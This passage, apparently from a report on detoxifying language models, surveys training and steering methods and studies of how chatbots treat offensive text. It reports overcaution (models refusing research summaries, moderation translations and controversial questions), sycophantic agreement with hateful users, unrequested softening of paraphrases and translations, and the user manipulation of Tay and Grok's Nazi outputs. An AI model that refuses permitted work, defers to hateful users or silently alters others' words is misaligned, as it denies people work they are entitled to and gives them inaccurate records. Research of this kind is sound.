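Steering changes a draft word by word, but a model can also criticise and rewrite a finished draft. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method to train an Anthropic chatbot without human labels for harmful answers. Their "constitution" was a list of roughly ten principles for training, much shorter than the document Anthropic now calls its constitution.

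The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will usually comply with a harmful request. If a user asked for something nastier to call Dana, the steps would be:

1. The model writes a draft containing a new insult.
2. A prewritten instruction asks it to identify anything harmful, racist, sexist or toxic in the draft. It replies that the insult demeans Dana and may be sexist.
3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the draft without the harmful content. It declines to insult her and offers help with a message about the deadline.
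4. The program repeats the critique and revision, each time with a principle drawn at random from the list.
5. The researchers pair the original request with the final revision and train a model on many such pairs.

The finished chatbot has learned to write something close to the final revision on its first attempt, so users don't have to wait for it to go through several drafts.

In the second stage of training, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model chooses the one that better follows a principle. The researchers use these choices, along with human judgements of helpfulness, to train a model that scores answers. They then train the new model to write answers that get high scores.

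Bai and colleagues found that repeated revision made answers progressively less harmful, and that asking the model for a critique first worked better than asking directly for a revision. Crowd workers rated the final chatbot less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels. However, the researchers had told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the ratings partly reflect a preference for explanation over refusal.

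That preference was deliberate. The company's previous chatbot often refused controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. Its raters had rewarded evasive answers because they were harmless. The new chatbot was supposed to decline harmful requests and explain why.

The method could still make a model soften text when no one asked it to. An instruction to remove all toxic content makes sense for an insult that the model invented, but it would make a translation of Martin's message inaccurate. The requests in this experiment came from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so a developer who wanted faithful translations would need to add ordinary translation requests and a principle that protects quoted words.

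### A limited answer instead of a refusal

OpenAI later trained models to give as much help as they safely could. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a change from judging the user's intention to judging the answer. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples in which it reasons about OpenAI's policies. In the second, it receives a reward for each answer, which increases with helpfulness and decreases in proportion to the severity of any unsafe content. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer alternative.

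For the request about Dana, a refusal would be safe but unhelpful. A blunt message about the missed deadline would be just as safe and more helpful, so it should earn a higher reward. A new insult would help the user directly but lose reward for the harm. A mild insult should lose less reward than a racist one, and a rule that only allows or forbids an answer can't express that difference in degree.

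The researchers tested this approach against training to refuse, in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The new approach improved safety on dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. It also made the remaining failures less severe and the answers considerably more helpful. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the training method, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

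A partial answer works better when the user wants information than when they want a faithful copy. A partial explanation of a dangerous chemical process can still teach the user something, but leaving the insult out of a translation of Martin's message would mislead its reader. If that omission doesn't lower the reward for helpfulness, training could favour translations that are clean and fluent but inaccurate.

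*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes it clear to the user that the model has declined.

### Asking the same model to try again

A user or a program can also ask a model to revise an answer without saying what is wrong with it. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether repeating the request keeps improving the answer. In each of ten rounds, they gave Zephyr-7B, a small open model, a general instruction to avoid harmful content. On a detoxification task, toxicity fell and then levelled off within six rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, the model did as well after one round as after several.

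A model's revisions converge when further rounds make little difference, but the final answer can still be offensive, especially if the model doesn't detect the offence. Six rounds also take several times as much computing as one answer, so a developer should check whether most of the improvement comes from the first two or three.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with non-toxic text, and measured how closely the activity matched that direction in each round. The match improved and then stabilised. The model's uncertainty also fell, in that repeated attempts increasingly produced answers with the same meaning.

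The internal change they describe as irreversible lasts only while the instructions stay the same. When they inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the model's internal activity immediately became much more toxic, even after several rounds of good instructions. Earlier corrections therefore offer little protection against a user who later asks for abuse. This is a reason to train the model on its corrections, which then affect its behavior in later conversations.

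*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, January 2026) describes a way to make models revise their own toxic output. Each model first flagged toxic expressions in its own output, and the researchers listed the 50 most frequent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". When a model later wrote a word on its list, it had to judge whether the sentence so far was toxic. If so, it rewrote the sentence and continued from the new version.

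This produced thousands of pairs of toxic sentences and rewrites for each model. The researchers trained the model on them with direct preference optimisation, which makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(rewrite) / P₀(rewrite)) − log(P(original) / P₀(original))])

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and P₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may depart from the starting model. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the rewrite relative to that of the original.

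The researchers tested the models on 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful. They counted an output as toxic if Perspective scored it above 50%:

| Model | Before training | Trained on ParaDetox | Trained on its own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% |
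| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% |

The models' own rewrites worked better than ParaDetox's human ones, perhaps because they corrected mistakes that each model had made. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same or rose. The training made toxic text rarer but didn't eliminate extreme cases, since the worst output from each model still scored at least 90% for toxicity. Building the pairs from 3,000 prompts took three hours for the smallest model and six and a half for Llama 3.1 8B.

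A less obvious drawback of the rewriting instructions is that they call for emphasising growth and potential over criticism. In one worked example, a complaint that students are lazy and don't want to work becomes a suggestion that they may benefit from more motivation and support. By that standard, Martin's complaint about Dana would become advice to encourage her. A model trained on many such pairs may do the same in summaries and translations, and this would improve its toxicity scores.

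### Adjusting the model's internal activity

Researchers can also change a model's activity directly as it writes. They often focus on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 of them. An earlier method selected the heads whose activity best helped a classifier tell toxic text from non-toxic text. But a head's activity might correlate with toxicity without causing it. For example, a head that responds to the names of minority groups could predict toxicity well in data where most mentions of those groups are hateful.

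In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to select attention heads that cause toxic output. They ranked heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that an outcome would occur with a feature and not without it. Nobody can observe the same text with and without the feature, so the researchers estimated a lower bound on this probability. They also accounted for influences that many heads share, such as the topic, by training a separate model to estimate them. They acknowledge that this method does not fully establish cause and effect inside the language model.

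After choosing the heads, they compared each head's activity on toxic sentences and on non-toxic paraphrases of them. As the model writes, the program adds this amount to the head's activity:

adjustment = α × σ × v

Here v is the average difference between non-toxic and toxic activity, σ is how much the activity varies in that direction, and α is the strength. A real head's activity consists of many numbers, but suppose it were just one, averaging 0.2 on toxic text and 0.6 on non-toxic text. Then v would be 0.4, and with a σ of 0.5 and an α of 5, the program would add 1.0.

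CausalDetox adjusted 36 heads in Llama 3 8B, which lowered the model's average toxicity score on prompts based on ToxiGen from 0.250 to 0.183. The earlier method of choosing heads lowered it to 0.208. On ParaDetox, the score fell from 0.475 to 0.379 with the earlier method and to 0.364 with CausalDetox. The largest advantage over the earlier method that Wang and colleagues highlight is "5.34%", which means a difference of 0.0534 on a scale from 0 to 1.

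Two people also rated a sample of 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the unadjusted model, 0.203 for the earlier method and 0.184 for CausalDetox. The difference between the two methods would amount to about one text in 60, so the ratings are stronger evidence for adjusting the heads than for the new way of choosing them.

Stronger adjustments can make the toxicity score almost meaningless, because text that says almost nothing is unlikely to insult anyone. With 72 heads and twice the usual strength, Llama's toxicity on ParaDetox fell to 0.011, but its fluency rating, as judged by a language model, dropped from 1.47 to 0.45, and perplexity more than doubled. The researchers recommend a moderate strength. They also tried choosing the adjustment for each input based on similar examples, which lowered toxicity slightly further, to 0.173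 on the ToxiGen prompts, but requires a search for those examples each time.

### Filtering or rewriting the training text

A model is less likely to write abuse if its training data contains less of it. The simplest approach is to delete toxic documents before training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained several versions of a model on web text filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter kept only the 22% of documents that scored 0.05 or lower, and it reduced the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.17. When the researchers also generated up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose one, the figure fell to 0.01.

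The strict filter made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. The decline was larger for text about women than for text about men, and larger for African American English than for White-Aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, it was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. But the filter also reduced toxicity in continuations of tweets written in African American English, where human raters' average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02.

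Welbl and colleagues also found that Perspective became less useful as the models improved. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores to be harmless. With the strictest filter, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further attempts to lower the score might therefore have made the model avoid mentioning gay people without making it less offensive.

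Another reason not to delete all offensive text is that a model has to learn insults to detect, translate or explain them. The strictly filtered model became much worse at predicting toxic documents, and a toxicity classifier built on its internal activity was also less accurate, with F1 falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote toxic text in the training data instead of deleting it. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite each text politely without changing its meaning. They also trained a smaller Qwen model on the toxic originals. As the larger model wrote, the program compared the two models' predictions and lowered the scores of words that the smaller model favoured.

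The strength of this adjustment depends on δ, the distance between the two sets of predictions:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

α is 0.09 when δ is 0.1 and 0.41 when δ is 1. A higher α makes the program suppress more words and lower their scores further. Where the two models agree, α is low and the program interferes little. The program generates several rewrites with different amounts of randomness and keeps the one with the highest average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

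The researchers then trained four existing models further on the rewritten texts. The table shows toxicity probability on ToxiGen for the kinds of hate that the rewritten data covered:

| Model | Untreated | DExperts | UniDetox | Corpus rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

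GPT-2 XL's toxicity also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on statements about disability, which the rewritten data did not cover. Most of the gain came from the adjustment during rewriting, since texts rewritten with the prompt alone reduced its score only from 0.54 to 0.48.

The trained models wrote less varied and less natural text. The proportion of distinct three-word sequences in GPT-2 XL's text fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7 to 18, although its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 41% to 39%. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs can become formulaic and lose sarcasm or emotional force.

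The experiment was also narrower than cleaning a whole training corpus, because the researchers rewrote only a collection of hate speech and used it to retrain models that had already learned from ordinary web text. Many hateful statements remain hateful when reworded politely, so a model trained on the polite versions may learn the prejudice and lose only the rude vocabulary. A stronger test would train one model from scratch on a rewritten web corpus and another on the original, then compare both the content and the politeness of their output about each group.

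### Whether newer methods still harm dialects

Welbl and colleagues hoped that less biased classifiers would reduce the damage to minority text. Some newer methods, including Constitutional AI and the self-reflective method of Zhang and colleagues, depend less on human toxicity labels because the model judges its own text. This removes one source of bias, but the model may have learned the same prejudice from its training data.

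The main results for CausalDetox, corpus rewriting and the self-reflective method cover toxicity and fluency, and in two cases general knowledge, but include no separate figures for African American English. A model could do well on all the reported measures and still handle the dialect worse than before, because the dialect makes up so little of most test data.

The 2026 experiment on silent correction showed that open models still favour standard English. However, it did not compare the models before and after detoxification, and the scarcity of the dialect in training data could also explain the preference. To isolate the effect of safety training, developers could repeat Xu and colleagues' test on current models, using the same pairs of harmless sentences before and after each stage.

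## What models do with offensive text by default

Chatbots from around 2020 often agreed with hateful remarks or added insults. Newer models agree less often, but several soften insults when the user has asked only for a paraphrase, a translation or a more polished draft. A milder version can spare a reader the original wording, but it can mislead someone who needs an accurate record of abuse.

### Three effects

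Dinan and colleagues sort chatbot failures into three effects. The *instigator effect* occurs when the chatbot itself produces something harmful. They also call it the Tay effect, after a Microsoft chatbot that wrote that it hated feminists. Microsoft shut Tay down in March 2016. Whether something is harmful can depend on the audience. In another of their examples, a chatbot read out a newspaper article saying Santa Claus was dead, which would matter only if a child was listening.

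The *yea-sayer effect*, also called the ELIZA effect, occurs when a chatbot goes along with something harmful the user wrote. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". A word list would probably miss this reply because "heck" is a very mild swear word.

In the *impostor effect*, the chatbot gives unsafe advice in a situation that calls for an expert. In one test, a person told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm named after the back pain for 10 p.m., and the person concluded it was safe to drink until then. Mixing alcohol with opioids can be fatal. Nothing in this exchange is offensive, but as in the yea-sayer effect, the system fails to recognise what kind of situation it is in.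 Dinan and colleagues think that better data and training can reduce the instigator effect, but that the other two require better understanding of the conversation.

### How often chatbots agreed with offensive comments

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the yea-sayer effect with a dataset called ToxiChat. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half at random and half because a classifier rated the last comment as offensive. They then had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a smaller model trained on Reddit conversations, each add a reply to every thread.

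Five crowd workers labelled each thread. They marked every comment as offensive or safe, and its *stance* towards each earlier comment as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. If one person writes "People from that village are born thieves" and another answers "They took my bike too", the answer contains no insult, but its stance is agreement. The researchers counted a comment as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five workers marked it that way. Stance was difficult to judge, and the workers' agreement on it was only 0.22, where 0 is chance.

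GPT-3 wrote 389 offensive replies (19%) and DialoGPT wrote 179 (9%). These rates would be lower in ordinary conversation, because the researchers deliberately chose many offensive threads. Human Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered and 13% of the safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so the replies come disproportionately from people who agree with it. A model trained on those replies learns that agreement is the usual response. Removing swear words from the training data does not change this. DialoGPT's developers filtered out threads with offensive phrases, but the model still produced offensive replies. Only 3% of them contained a word from a list of profanities, compared with 40% for GPT-3 and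 66% for Reddit users.

Politeness did not prevent agreement either. Two people judged several chatbots' replies to 250 offensive threads, with a third settling their disagreements:

| Chatbot | Offensive | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
| DialoGPT, trained further on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |

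Facebook had trained Blender on 5,000 polite conversations meant to teach it empathy, among other skills. It was the least offensive of the chatbots but the most likely to agree with offensive comments, often opening with a phrase such as "I know right?" At least 12% of its replies agreed with an offensive comment in a way the judges did not mark as offensive. A developer who looked only at toxicity would have chosen Blender and missed this agreement.

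### Which replies to abuse people find appropriate

Users also insult the chatbot itself. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, found abuse, most of it sexual, in about 5% of 600,000 conversations with American customers. They condensed it into 109 typical remarks and put these to Siri, Alexa, other assistants and a range of research and adult chatbots in the summer of 2018. Crowd workers then rated the replies for how acceptable they would be at work. These are the average scores for some types of reply, from 0 to 1:

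| Type of reply | All abuse | After sexualised insults | After sexual demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.491 | 0.465 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.465 | 0.420 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.453 | 0.434 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.401 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Flirting | 0.344 | 0.322 | 0.345 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

Polite refusal ranked first overall, but the commercial assistants rarely used it. Cortana refused politely 17% of the time and Alexa 2%. The researchers also trained a chatbot on Reddit data after removing abusive remarks, and it still sounded flirtatious 44% of the time. When a user said they loved watching porn, it replied "Please tell me more about that!", which would have been appropriate if the user had mentioned a harmless hobby.

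Preferences also varied with age. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average of 0.308, while the younger groups gave them between 0.427 and 0.445. The difference between the best and worst types of reply was smaller than the usual spread of scores within one type, so a reply's wording probably mattered as much as its type. The raters were also bystanders, and a reply they consider appropriate may not stop the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser regard stopping it as the real goal.

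### Agreement in newer models

Recent research treats agreement with users as part of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini with earlier OpenAI models on debatable opinions. The newer models agreed with users much less but took neutral positions much more often. Their answers still varied with the language of the question, especially on atheism and abortion.

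A neutral answer to a hateful remark is better than agreement, but it may still suggest that the remark is a reasonable opinion. If a user says that women exaggerate their problems at work, replying "people have different views on this" treats the insult as one side of a debate.

Models can also recognise that something is wrong without telling the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had models judge opinions in isolation and then reply to users who held them. When Llama had disagreed with an opinion, it partly agreed with the user 46.8% of the time. When it had partly agreed, it fully agreed with the user 39.5% of the time. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, models that had judged a user to be in the wrong often left this out of their reply. A model could therefore do well on a labelled test of hate detection and still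 go along with a hateful user.

Models can also give in to repeated pressure from users. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models for this, counting how many turns each one took to give in and how often it changed its position. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted better, while training models to be helpful assistants increased sycophancy. Asking a model to take a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates.

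These tests cover opinions and moral judgements in general. Developers train their models specifically against hate, so a current assistant probably endorses hateful remarks less often than it defers to users on ordinary opinions. Researchers could check this by repeating ToxiChat's stance labelling with current assistants.

### Softening in paraphrases

The clearest evidence that models soften offensive text without being asked comes from a study by Ferrara and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences. They started with 599 slang, derogatory and taboo expressions from specialist dictionaries, emphasizing slurs against Black, gay and transgender people and insults to women. They then collected up to 45 sentences for each expression, 23,347 sentences in all, from a large collection of English web pages. The prompt was simply "Paraphrase the following sentence", and the model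 refused only 0.3% of the 70,041 requests.

Ten linguists, all native English speakers, then rated a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. They did not know which sentences were paraphrases. They used four levels: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). For the originals at a given level c, the researchers calculated the average shift:

Δc = (1/N) × the sum of (level of the paraphrase − level of the original)

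N is the number of paraphrases of those originals. A negative result means that the paraphrases were milder.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

The published figures imply that about 31% of derogatory sentences fell two levels, 28% fell one, 38% stayed the same and 3% rose one, for an average drop of about 0.87 levels. More than half of the taboo sentences became informal.

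Part of this pattern would appear even if the model changed nothing. A taboo sentence is at the top of the scale, so disagreement between raters can only move it down, just as it can only move a polite sentence up. But random disagreement would move about as many sentences up as down. The researchers tested for this and found far more downward movement than chance would produce.

One of their examples is a question about HIV that opens with "Hey," and a slur for gay men. Two of the model's three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual", and the third began "Hey there". The original probably comes from a letter to Dan Savage, a gay American advice columnist who asked readers in the 1990s to greet him with that word in order to reclaim it. If so, the model removed a friendly use of the slur, and "individual" made a familiar greeting impersonal.

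Ferrara and colleagues conclude that safety training causes the softening. This is plausible, but they did not compare the model's paraphrases with those of a version without that training, or with people's. The task itself may cause some of the softening, because a paraphrase has to change some words and many slurs have no neutral synonym. The study also tested only one small model, on isolated English sentences. A larger model, or one told that the user was documenting harassment, might keep more of the original.

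Automatic audits could miss this kind of softening. When the researchers asked six open language models to rate the same sentences, the models' estimates of the shift for taboo sentences ranged from −0.60 to −2.33. Some models mostly gave the paraphrase the same rating as the original. The best classifier, a simple one trained on the linguists' ratings, had an F1 of only 0.53.

### Polishing a message

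People often ask an assistant to improve a message before they send it. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four open models, "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Llama 3.1 8B changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

To measure what was lost, the researchers trained a model to predict how toxic people had rated each original message. On the originals, its predictions had a correlation of 0.830 with the human ratings. After Llama's polishing, this fell to 0.345, so 42% of the signal remained. They made the same comparison for politeness and topic, and also translated the messages into German and back as a control:

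| Treatment | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept | Topic kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 67% | 98% |
| Translation into German and back | 92% | 89% | 98% |

A message can be reworded without being softened. Translating messages into German and back changed about 21% of the words but kept most of the toxicity signal. The amount of softening also depends heavily on the model. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, while Qwen3 14B removed it from 26%. Llama also refused to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity test, almost all of them among the most hostile.

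Many people would expect polishing to make a message more courteous, so a request to polish is a weaker test of unrequested softening than a request to paraphrase. The researchers therefore also asked the models to preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity. One model complied, mainly by changing almost nothing, and another ignored the instruction. Users who want to improve a message's grammar but keep its anger may have to ask for grammar corrections only.

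### Insults added in translation

A translation can contain an insult that the original does not. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system from Meta, calls this *added toxicity*. It can result from a wrong word choice or from a *hallucination*, where the system produces text with no basis in the source. The paper also argues that a general-purpose translator should translate toxic language when the source contains it.

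*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found that 0% to 5% of translations, depending on the language, contained toxicity that was not in the source. Languages with little training data tended to have the most. Added toxicity was most common in sentences about sexual orientation, gender and disability, so it mostly affected groups that already receive a lot of abuse. For 84% of the languages, toxicity was related to how little the system relied on the source sentence, which suggests that hallucination is a cause.

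Correcting added insults can introduce other errors into the translation. When the method in *ReSeTOX* (2023) detects an added insult, it adjusts the parts of the model that control attention to earlier words, then searches for a new translation. Sometimes this produces the right word, but other times it produces a harmless word with a different meaning or leaves the word out.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents newer systems for 1,600 languages and tests them for added toxicity in 207. A classifier scores the source and the translation. Because the classifier is harsher on some languages than others, the researchers subtract each language's average score for harmless sentences. If a source sentence scores 0.3 above its language's average and the translation scores 1.1 above its own, the added toxicity is 0.8. The new systems and the older ones used for comparison largely preserved the toxicity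 level of the source. But all the test sentences were harmless, so the test could not show whether a system removes insults.

### Insults lost in translation

Some models refuse to translate offensive text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta, examines this problem in content moderation. Many languages lack a good toxicity detector, so a platform can translate posts into English and use an English one. In 13 of 16 languages, translating first worked better than the best available detector that had not been trained on similar text. But when Llama 3.1 8B was the translation model, it sometimes refused toxic posts, the ones a moderator most needs to see. After further training on translation examples, people who checked samples in five languages found no remaining refusals. However, this training made toxicity detection less accurate in some languages with little data.

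Refusals can also be arbitrary. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%. One of these models translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its safety filter blocked the Czech version. A news agency using such a system could publish a complete story in one country and the same story with text missing in another.

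Machine translation softens offensive language more than professional subtitles do in some cases and less in others. Alshalan, Farghal and Haider (2025), in *Netflix versus Google Translate*, compared Arabic translations of 110 vulgar terms from the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Google Translate understated 100 of them, while Netflix's subtitles understated 64 and left out 16. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* found that the professional subtitles for two films mostly deleted swear words and taboo expressions, whereas ChatGPT mostly kept them. Changing ChatGPT's prompt made little difference.

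Subtitlers have reasons to soften offensive language, including local norms and the short time each line stays on screen, but a novel gives the translator more room. *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* compares translations of *Woman at Point Zero*, Nawal El Saadawi's novel about a woman whom men abuse throughout her life. ChatGPT and DeepSeek translated it fluently but tended to weaken or misread its taboo expressions, while the published human translation preserved more of their force. The comparison is small, with 20 expressions according to the abstract and 50 according to the introduction. But the researchers' concern is reasonable, because El Saadawi uses taboo words to expose violence against women, and softening them would help to conceal it.

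Implied insults are easier to lose in translation than explicit ones. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a human-checked method for keeping harmful expressions when translating Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. Its developers warn that context-dependent insults may still disappear, and they recommend having a wider range of people judge the translations.

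### Refusals and stereotypes in summaries

A missing insult is harder to notice in a summary than in a translation, because summaries are meant to leave things out. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related task. They split interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence into short passages, asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each, and compared the results with themes that human researchers had found.

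The models refused 44% of the requests on average, most often on the grounds that the violence was too graphic. They almost always refused requests containing the n-word, although the men were not using it as an insult. For some of the men, the models left out up to 65% of what they had described. The refusals occurred even though the prompts stated that the work was for research into survivors' experiences.

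A refusal is obvious when one person asks one question, but here a program combined thousands of answers into a single list of themes. Someone who read only the list would not know how much was missing. The usual quality scores did not reveal the problem either, because experiments with more refusals did not score noticeably worse.

The lists could also contain claims that the men had not made. One theme was "Gang Affiliation Codes: Blood Gangs", but the researchers reread the passages behind it and found that they were mainly about injuries and fights. The theme contains no rude words, so a toxicity detector would be unlikely to flag it. It could still do more harm than a swear word if a hospital or the police took it as a finding about the men.

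Both Llama models date from 2024, and the smaller one has only a billion parameters, so current models would probably refuse less. To test ordinary summaries, researchers could insert insults of known strength into emails or meeting notes, then count how many summaries mention the insults and how many of those name the right speaker.

### When softening helps and when it misleads

The case for softening is strongest when the writer of a message has asked for help with it. Someone who writes "drunk moron" in anger may be grateful an hour later for a calmer version, which also spares the other person the insult. Chen and Chen add that polishing gives writers some privacy, because the recipient cannot easily tell how upset they are. A reader may also want to follow an unpleasant discussion without seeing the offensive words.

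These reasons mostly don't apply when the text reports somebody else's words. A softened translation of Martin's message would benefit Martin, who wrote the insult, at Dana's expense. An added insult would harm Martin, who could face a disciplinary hearing for something he never wrote. Either error makes the translation useless as evidence.

Journalists need exact words for a similar reason. If a minister uses a slur in a speech and the translation replaces it with "critical remarks", foreign readers cannot judge the minister or understand the protests that follow. A newspaper may decide to mask the slur, but its editors have to know what it was first.

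How softening affects content moderation depends on what the moderators want to find. Chen and Chen simulated a platform that ranks messages by hostility, with half of the senders using Llama to polish their messages. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, the ranking identified 73% of those who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who used Llama. Part of this drop is harmless, because a polished message may no longer contain any abuse to remove. The drop is a problem when a polished message still expresses a threat or prejudice, or when moderators are looking for a person who has been harassing someone for weeks.

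A sensible default would be for models to preserve the strength of other people's words, and to soften a user's own words only when the user asks or the request clearly implies it. Developers would have to measure whether models do both. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls for tests of how well models preserve style and cultural content as well as how much toxicity they remove.

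### Whether telling the user is enough

Anthropic's rule against silently watered-down help suggests a compromise in which the model softens the text and tells the user it has done so. But the user may not be the final reader. If a manager forwards a softened translation to the personnel office without the note, the office can't tell that anything is missing.

Giving a model a general warning that messages have been polished also does little to help it recover their original meaning. Chen and Chen told a language model that an AI system had polished the messages and asked it to judge what the original writers had felt. This recovered only 6% of the toxicity signal the model had lost to Llama's polishing. Another model, retrained on polished messages, recovered 39%. Neither could do much better, because mildly rude and very hostile messages had often become nearly identical.

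Those readers were all models, and people might make better use of a warning. The warning also said only that the wording and tone might have changed. A more specific note, such as "The original calls Dana lazy and compares her to a cow, which is a fairly strong insult to a woman", would tell the manager what Martin did even if the translation is mild. Researchers could test this by giving people a softened translation with no note, a general warning or a specific note, and asking them how serious the original was.

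A specific note takes about as much space as the insult, so it is often simpler to translate the insult accurately. If readers may not want to see the insult, the system can hide it until they click. In automated work, such as sorting thousands of complaints, the notes may go unread, so besides keeping the originals, the system should report how many passages it softened or refused. People can then check the ones that matter.

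## Deployed systems and field trials

Some users try to provoke deployed systems, and developers sometimes change these systems without enough testing. As a result, several systems have insulted people in public. Researchers have also run field trials where they invited people to reconsider or reword their own messages. On Twitter, such a prompt reduced offensive replies by about 6%.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the project's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating users' racially charged remarks and then producing its own. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's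 *Tay (chatbot)*.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability in Tay, and said the company had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. He did not say in the apology what the vulnerability was.

Repeating abuse and learning from it are separate problems for a chatbot. A chatbot that repeats a user's slur under its own name makes the slur its own statement, and a single prankster can cause this. A filter on outgoing posts could catch much of this repetition. A chatbot that learns from abusive users can also write new insults that no user sent, so its developer has to control what it learns from as well. Microsoft took Tay offline, which protected the people it was insulting but left both fixes untested.

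### Grok's instruction to match the tone

xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X on 8 July 2025. It also insulted people outside the United States. eWeek reports that it was accused of insulting Turkey's President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the country's founder. Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation, and a court restricted access to Grok's content there.

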